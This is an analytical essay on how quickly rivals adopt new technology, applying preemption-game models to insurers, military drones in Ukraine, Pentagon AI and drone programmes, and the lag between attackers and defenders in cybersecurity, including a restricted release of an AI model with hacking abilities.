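*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) models two firms choosing when to adopt a technology whose cost falls over time. One firm may adopt early to forestall the other, which then adopts later. But if the gain from going first is small enough, both may wait and adopt late, at the same time.

Suppose two insurers each make $10 million a year. If only one automates its claims, it takes customers from the other and makes $16 million a year, while its rival makes $7 million. Once both have automated, each makes $11 million. The system costs $9 million in year 1, $4 million in year 2 and $1 million from year 3. Each insurer sees immediately when the other buys the system and can buy it right away too.

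| What happens | First insurer, five-year total | Second insurer, five-year total |
|---|---|---|
| Neither buys | $50 million | $50 million |
| First buys in year 1, second in year 2 | $51 million | $47 million |
| Both buy in year 2 | $50 million | $50 million |
| Both buy in year 3 | $52 million | $52 million |

If the first insurer expects its rival to buy in year 2, it does better by buying in year 1. The rival, which is losing customers, then follows in year 2 instead of waiting for the lowest price. But if each expects the other to wait until year 3, neither gains by buying sooner. Buying in year 1 would bring $51 million instead of $52 million, and buying in year 2 only $50 million, because the other would follow at once. The same profits can therefore lead to a race or to a late, simultaneous switch, depending on what each insurer expects. If being the only insurer to have bought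 were worth $18 million a year instead of $16 million, buying in year 1 would bring $53 million, which is more than waiting would.

A real race can start even earlier than in this example. Hoppe (2002), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, explains that if one firm plans to adopt on the best possible date, its rival would like to adopt just before it, the first firm would then like to adopt before that, and so on. The planned date stops moving earlier only when adopting first costs so much that the first adopter is no better off than the follower.

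When three or more firms are rivals, the race itself can make them adopt together. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014), in *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*, show that if firms compete hard to be second, the second one adopts early. A firm that wanted to be first would have to pay even more for a short time as the only adopter, so the first and second adopt at the same moment.

The evidence from real firms is thinner than the theory. Hoppe cites a study of American newspapers in the 1960s, which found that a paper was less likely to adopt offset presses if its town's only other paper had closed. That fits the idea that papers bought presses partly to forestall each other. But a study of British machine tools found little sign that this kind of rivalry affected adoption. Firms can also gain by letting a rival go first and make the mistakes. In a study of 50 markets, almost half of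 the pioneers failed.

In Hoppe's model, a small change in the chance that a technology works can switch firms from waiting to racing to adopt it. One convincing success with AI agents could therefore have a large effect on an industry whose firms have been watching one another.

### From firms to states

Waiting is less stable between states because they can hide what they adopt. If one insurer in the example could hide its purchase for a year, it would buy in year 2, have the market to itself until its rival bought in year 3, and make $55 million. Waiting works only if each side can see when the other adopts. Rivals can see a drone factory from above but can't see new software on existing drones.

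A state that falls behind a rival may lose territory, whereas a firm would lose customers, so the state has a stronger reason to follow quickly. Weapons can also leave both sides worse off once both have them. *Characterizing Coordination in Investment Timing* (Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel, 2011) shows that in such cases two rivals may both hold back forever, provided that neither would gain enough by adopting first. Arms control treaties are meant to secure this outcome.

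The US Department of War (2026) has called the adoption of military AI "a race". In the game, expecting the other side to race can be reason enough to race. The game also assumes that players can adopt once they decide to, but armies often can't.

### Money and organisation

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that how much money and organisational change a military innovation requires determines which states can adopt it. The organisational change includes changes to the armed forces' training, career paths and ideas about what wins battles.

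His best-known example, recounted in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018), is the aircraft carrier. Britain's Royal Navy invented it in 1918, but led the world in battleship warfare and at first expected carriers to supply aircraft to spot targets for the battleships. The American and Japanese navies used the carrier as a mobile airfield that could attack on its own. Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* notes that all three navies had similar technology between the wars, and that the Americans worked out much of how to use it during the Second World War.

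After the war, most countries could not afford carriers or manage the reorganisation they required, so they bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to threaten other countries' carriers. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, were extremely expensive but needed little reorganisation, so whether a country got them depended on money.

AI software is cheap by military standards, which suggests organisation will matter more than money. Horowitz expected AI to spread quickly between armed forces if its military uses stayed close to commercial ones, leaving the first adopter with only a short advantage. If the important uses came from secret military research, they would be harder to copy. He warned that the United States could repeat Britain's experience by inventing the technology but using it less well than others. A guest interviewed by ChinaTalk about AI and warfare worried that China might reach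 the same capabilities later but adopt them faster.

### Drones in Ukraine

Drone adoption in the war in Ukraine was among the fastest on record for a military technology. Most of the drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers while watching live video in a headset. Hobbyists had raced similar machines for years. An FPV drone costs $300 to $400, according to Just Security.

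| Year | Drones of all kinds made in Ukraine | FPV drones |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | No comparable figure | 3,000 to 5,000 made |
| 2023 | 800,000 | No comparable figure |
| 2024 | 2.2 million | About 1.2 million supplied to the armed forces |
| 2025 | At least 4 million | About 3 million supplied to the armed forces |
| 2026 | 7 million planned | Capacity to make more than 8 million |

The totals come from *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (Euromaidan Press, 2026). The FPV figures for 2024 and 2025 come from the defence minister, as reported in *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025* (Hubina, 2025). Other counts differ. Georgetown Security Studies Review gives 600,000 for 2023, and Interfax-Ukraine reports an estimate of 1.7 million for 2024 that leaves out orders from charities, military units and city councils. According to TechRadar, 2026 output is on track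 for 5 or 6 million, below the official plan.

If Ukraine's drone output levels off at 6 million a year, a logistic curve through the 2023 and 2025 totals gives about 3.4 years for output to grow from 10% to 90% of that level. If it levels off at 20 million, which a deputy defence minister says Ukraine could make with enough money from its allies, that growth takes about 4.9 years. Drones spread about as fast as hybrid corn did in Iowa, even though Ukraine was under existential pressure and the parts were already on sale.

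A shortage of artillery shells led Ukraine to adopt FPV drones, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025*. The council says that these drones now cause 60 percent of Russian losses, although it has an obvious interest in a high figure. New companies quickly entered the market to meet the demand. OSW (2025), a Polish research centre, counted 41 new aircraft and drone makers in 2022, 132 in 2023 and 183 in 2024.

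The war also removed obstacles inside the state. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, reports that testing and approving an unmanned system took one to two years before 2022 and can now take as little as two weeks. Soldiers accept the risk because the drones are cheap and have alternatives. "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it," one soldier told Steckler. Senior commanders at first dismissed FPV drones as too low-tech, but units at the front demanded them.

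Some of this was a deployment overhang, since the commanders' doubts delayed the use of a weapon that already worked. But the shell shortage also made drones more useful. An army with plenty of shells would have had less reason to train thousands of pilots.

### How quickly rivals copied

Russia and Ukraine now each make millions of unmanned systems a year, so neither kept cheap drones to itself for long. Each side copied the other. Russia took an early lead with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which keeps the pilot in control when the enemy jams radio signals. Ukrainian leaders doubted these too until Ukraine's forces were losing ground to them.

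The United States copied Iran's Shahed attack drone. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps fifteen employees, reverse-engineered it, and its version was flying in combat within a year of the company winning a $30 million contract. Ukraine responded to the original Shahed with interceptor drones. By early 2026 its firms were making up to 1,000 a day, and in February the drones made 70 percent of the Shahed interceptions around Kyiv, according to Just Security.

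In Fudenberg and Tirole's game, fast copying should encourage waiting because it reduces the reward for adopting first. But Russia and Ukraine are already at war, so even a few months' advantage can be very valuable to them.

### How much of this is AI?

Most of these drones need a human pilot. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, and soldiers told Steckler that an FPV pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective. Groups of drones that coordinate with one another are still immature, and in January 2026 the head of a Ukrainian drone company called reports about them "overstated".

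AI helps mainly in the last part of the flight, when it can keep a drone on course towards a chosen target after the radio link fails. Steckler cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. One company's guidance module costs $300. If a $400 drone reaches its target 15 percent of the time, each arrival costs about $2,700. Adding the module would raise the drone's price to $700 but, at a 75 percent success rate, lower the cost per arrival to about $930.

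That is a large saving, but a drone that chooses its own targets is much harder to build. The small drones that Ukraine uses most can't carry the computers and sensors this requires, and smoke, decoys and wreckage confuse the software. War sped up the use of a simple technology that worked, but it has not yet done the same for full autonomy because much of that capability doesn't fit on a cheap drone.

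### The American response

By one estimate, the United States makes about 100,000 combat drones a year. Its armed forces have tried to catch up several times. In 2023 the Pentagon started Replicator, a programme to field several thousand autonomous systems within two years, but by August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, which cost roughly $100,000 each and had struggled against Russian jamming.

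Two officials who worked on Replicator blamed bureaucracy. The programme had no budget of its own, so its money came through the Army, Navy and Air Force, which insisted on their usual contracts. A committee of the services chose the aircraft. Units also received drones without new doctrine on how to fight with them.

In July 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth admitted that American units lacked the small drones that modern combat requires, and ordered the services to set up experimental drone units by September, as DefenseScoop reported. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires the latest AI models to reach troops within 30 days of public release. According to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, a senior official said the department had never used AI "to its full potential", which is in effect a description of an overhang.

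The Pentagon's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* then placed several drone programmes under a single manager, with deadlines at 30, 60, 90 and 120 days. Nobody had been named to the post when Inside Unmanned Systems published *The Pentagon’s New Drone Czar*.

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a larger reorganisation, the Autonomous Warfare Command, to bring the military's scattered drone work under one four-star headquarters. *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026) reported that the Army was creating its own command. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reported that the other services will have theirs too.

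In a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon set out plans to nominate a commander for its Autonomous Warfare Command by 7 January 2027, and it wants the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't pass a law in time.

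### Use or only spending?

An earlier Army programme shows that an armed force can spend heavily on drones and hardly use them. From 2014 the Army paired its Apache helicopters with Shadow drones, which were meant to find targets for the pilots. The Shadow took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in some weather that an Apache could. Some units began going to war without their Shadows. The Army continued the pairing until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, partly because officers who reported success were more likely to be promoted. Steckler served in a squadron that the Army honoured partly for its commitment to the pairing.

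Software has spread faster. Maven, a system that helps officers select targets, first used computer vision, which raised the number of targets it could process from under 100 a day to 1,000. Adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000, according to an official Steckler cites. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran. Maven had been in development since 2017, so its users already had the data and connections that Claude needed. But Steckler notes that the strikes did not bring strategic success, so the number of targets is weak evidence that the military fights better.

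Alarm about rivals has so far led to more actual use where a central office can install software for existing staff than where thousands of units have to train pilots, share out radio frequencies and learn new tactics. The Army's new drone course lasts three weeks, but Ukrainian soldiers consider three months the minimum. In 2024 the captain of an American warship fighting the Houthis in Yemen postponed an AI software update because he wasn't sure he could trust it in combat.

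Rushing equipment into service can also reduce its use later. In 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its weapons-testing office by nearly 74 percent. Ukraine can do without long tests because its soldiers try cheap drones every day and discard the bad ones. A peacetime army gets no such feedback, and soldiers who receive untested equipment may not use it.

Steckler thinks a total war with a country like China would remove most American barriers to adoption, but perhaps too late. The United States would still need replacements for Chinese drone parts, factories to build drones in large numbers, and troops who knew how to use them. Ukraine was already at war and still needed more than a year to reach large-scale production.

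### Why attackers can adopt faster than defenders

In computer security, attackers need much less organisation than defenders. AI that can find weaknesses in software is useful both to criminals and spies, who want to break in, and to defenders, who want to fix the weaknesses first. A small criminal group can start using a new model within days, without anyone's approval, and if an attempt fails, it can try another target.

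A defender has to confirm that a software weakness is real, write a patch and check that it doesn't break anything else. Then every user has to install it. A hospital can't restart its patient records system whenever an update arrives, and it may need the manufacturer's permission to change the software in a scanner. Users also have a reason to let others install an update first and discover any faults, as some firms wait for a rival to try a new technology.

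The effect of the two lags can be put in a simple formula. Suppose attackers start using a weakness A days after it becomes known, and defenders repair their machines at a steady rate, taking τ (tau) days on average. The average number of days for which a machine is open to attack is

E = τ × e^(−A/τ)

If the attackers' lag (A) and the defenders' average repair time (τ) are both 30 days, E is about 11 days. If AI cuts the attackers' lag to one day and the repair time stays the same, E rises to 29 days. To bring E back to 11 days, defenders would have to cut their average repair time to 12 days. AI can help defenders find weaknesses and write repairs, but it does less to speed up the hospital's decision to restart its systems.

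The WannaCry attack of May 2017, which did not involve AI, showed how long organisations can take to install security patches. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but the attack still disrupted about a third of the National Health Service's trusts in England. The UK's National Audit Office found that every infected NHS organisation had been running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows.

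### Claude Mythos Preview and HAWK

In 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to organisations that would use it for defence. The company wanted to give them time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers had anything as capable.

In the formula, a head start of H days multiplies E by e^(−H/τ) if defenders spend the whole time installing repairs. A 60-day head start cuts exposure by 86 percent for an organisation that takes 30 days on average to install a repair, but by only 28 percent for one that takes 180. Restriction therefore helps most where defenders are quick. The benefit is smaller if defenders spend much of the head start finding weaknesses, because they can't install a repair before it exists.

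The case of HAWK went unusually well for the defence. HAWK was a method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or a piece of software. It was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Mythos Preview and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halves its key strength. For a key with 128 bits of strength, this cuts the work of breaking it from 2^128 steps to 2^64, a reduction by a factor of about 18 billion billion.

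HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). They could act quickly because nobody was using HAWK yet. If it had already been protecting bank cards and car software, replacing it could have taken years. AI therefore helps defenders most when they use it to check a design before anyone depends on it.

The attack took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. If the cost of the attack fell at the same rate, it would be about $7,700 a year later and $600 the year after. A restriction on one model also stops being effective when another developer releases an equally capable one. Restrictions can give defenders months to prepare, perhaps longer, but defenders can't rely on them indefinitely.

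### Does restriction make later shocks worse?

Narayanan expects AI to spread slowly, but he opposes efforts to keep it from spreading. He argues in his slides that such "nonproliferation" makes shocks "much more sudden when they do occur". He would rather make society more resilient, and he thinks concentrating power in a few companies and governments makes it less resilient.

The lag model from earlier shows how this could happen. Suppose each month's best model can find 100 more weaknesses in a country's software than the last, and programmers can repair 100 a month. If every model is public, attackers and defenders learn of 100 new weaknesses each month, and the programmers keep up. If a government keeps the models from everyone for a year, the attackers' lag grows. If the latest model then leaks, that lag drops to zero and attackers can find 1,200 weaknesses at once, which take a year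 to repair.

WannaCry supports part of this argument. According to Microsoft, the attackers used a tool stolen from the US National Security Agency. The agency had kept the underlying weakness for its own use, so companies had no reason to prepare for it.

But if a capability is released to defenders rather than kept from everyone, the programmers in the example can use the models during the year to repair all 1,200 weaknesses before the leak. The argument for restriction is strongest when the defenders with access maintain most of the software that matters and their customers install repairs promptly. Publishing a repair helps attackers work out what was wrong, so the head start for each weakness begins to shrink as soon as its repair is public.

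Narayanan's objection applies more strongly to organisations outside the selected group. A large software company with early access may fix its products in time, while the small firm that wrote a hospital's booking system learns of its weaknesses only when attackers do. The small firm will also have had less practice, because it never faced the smaller attacks that weaker public models would have made possible. Giving such firms early access, and helping hospitals pay to install fixes, would make a restricted release more useful and a later leak less damaging.
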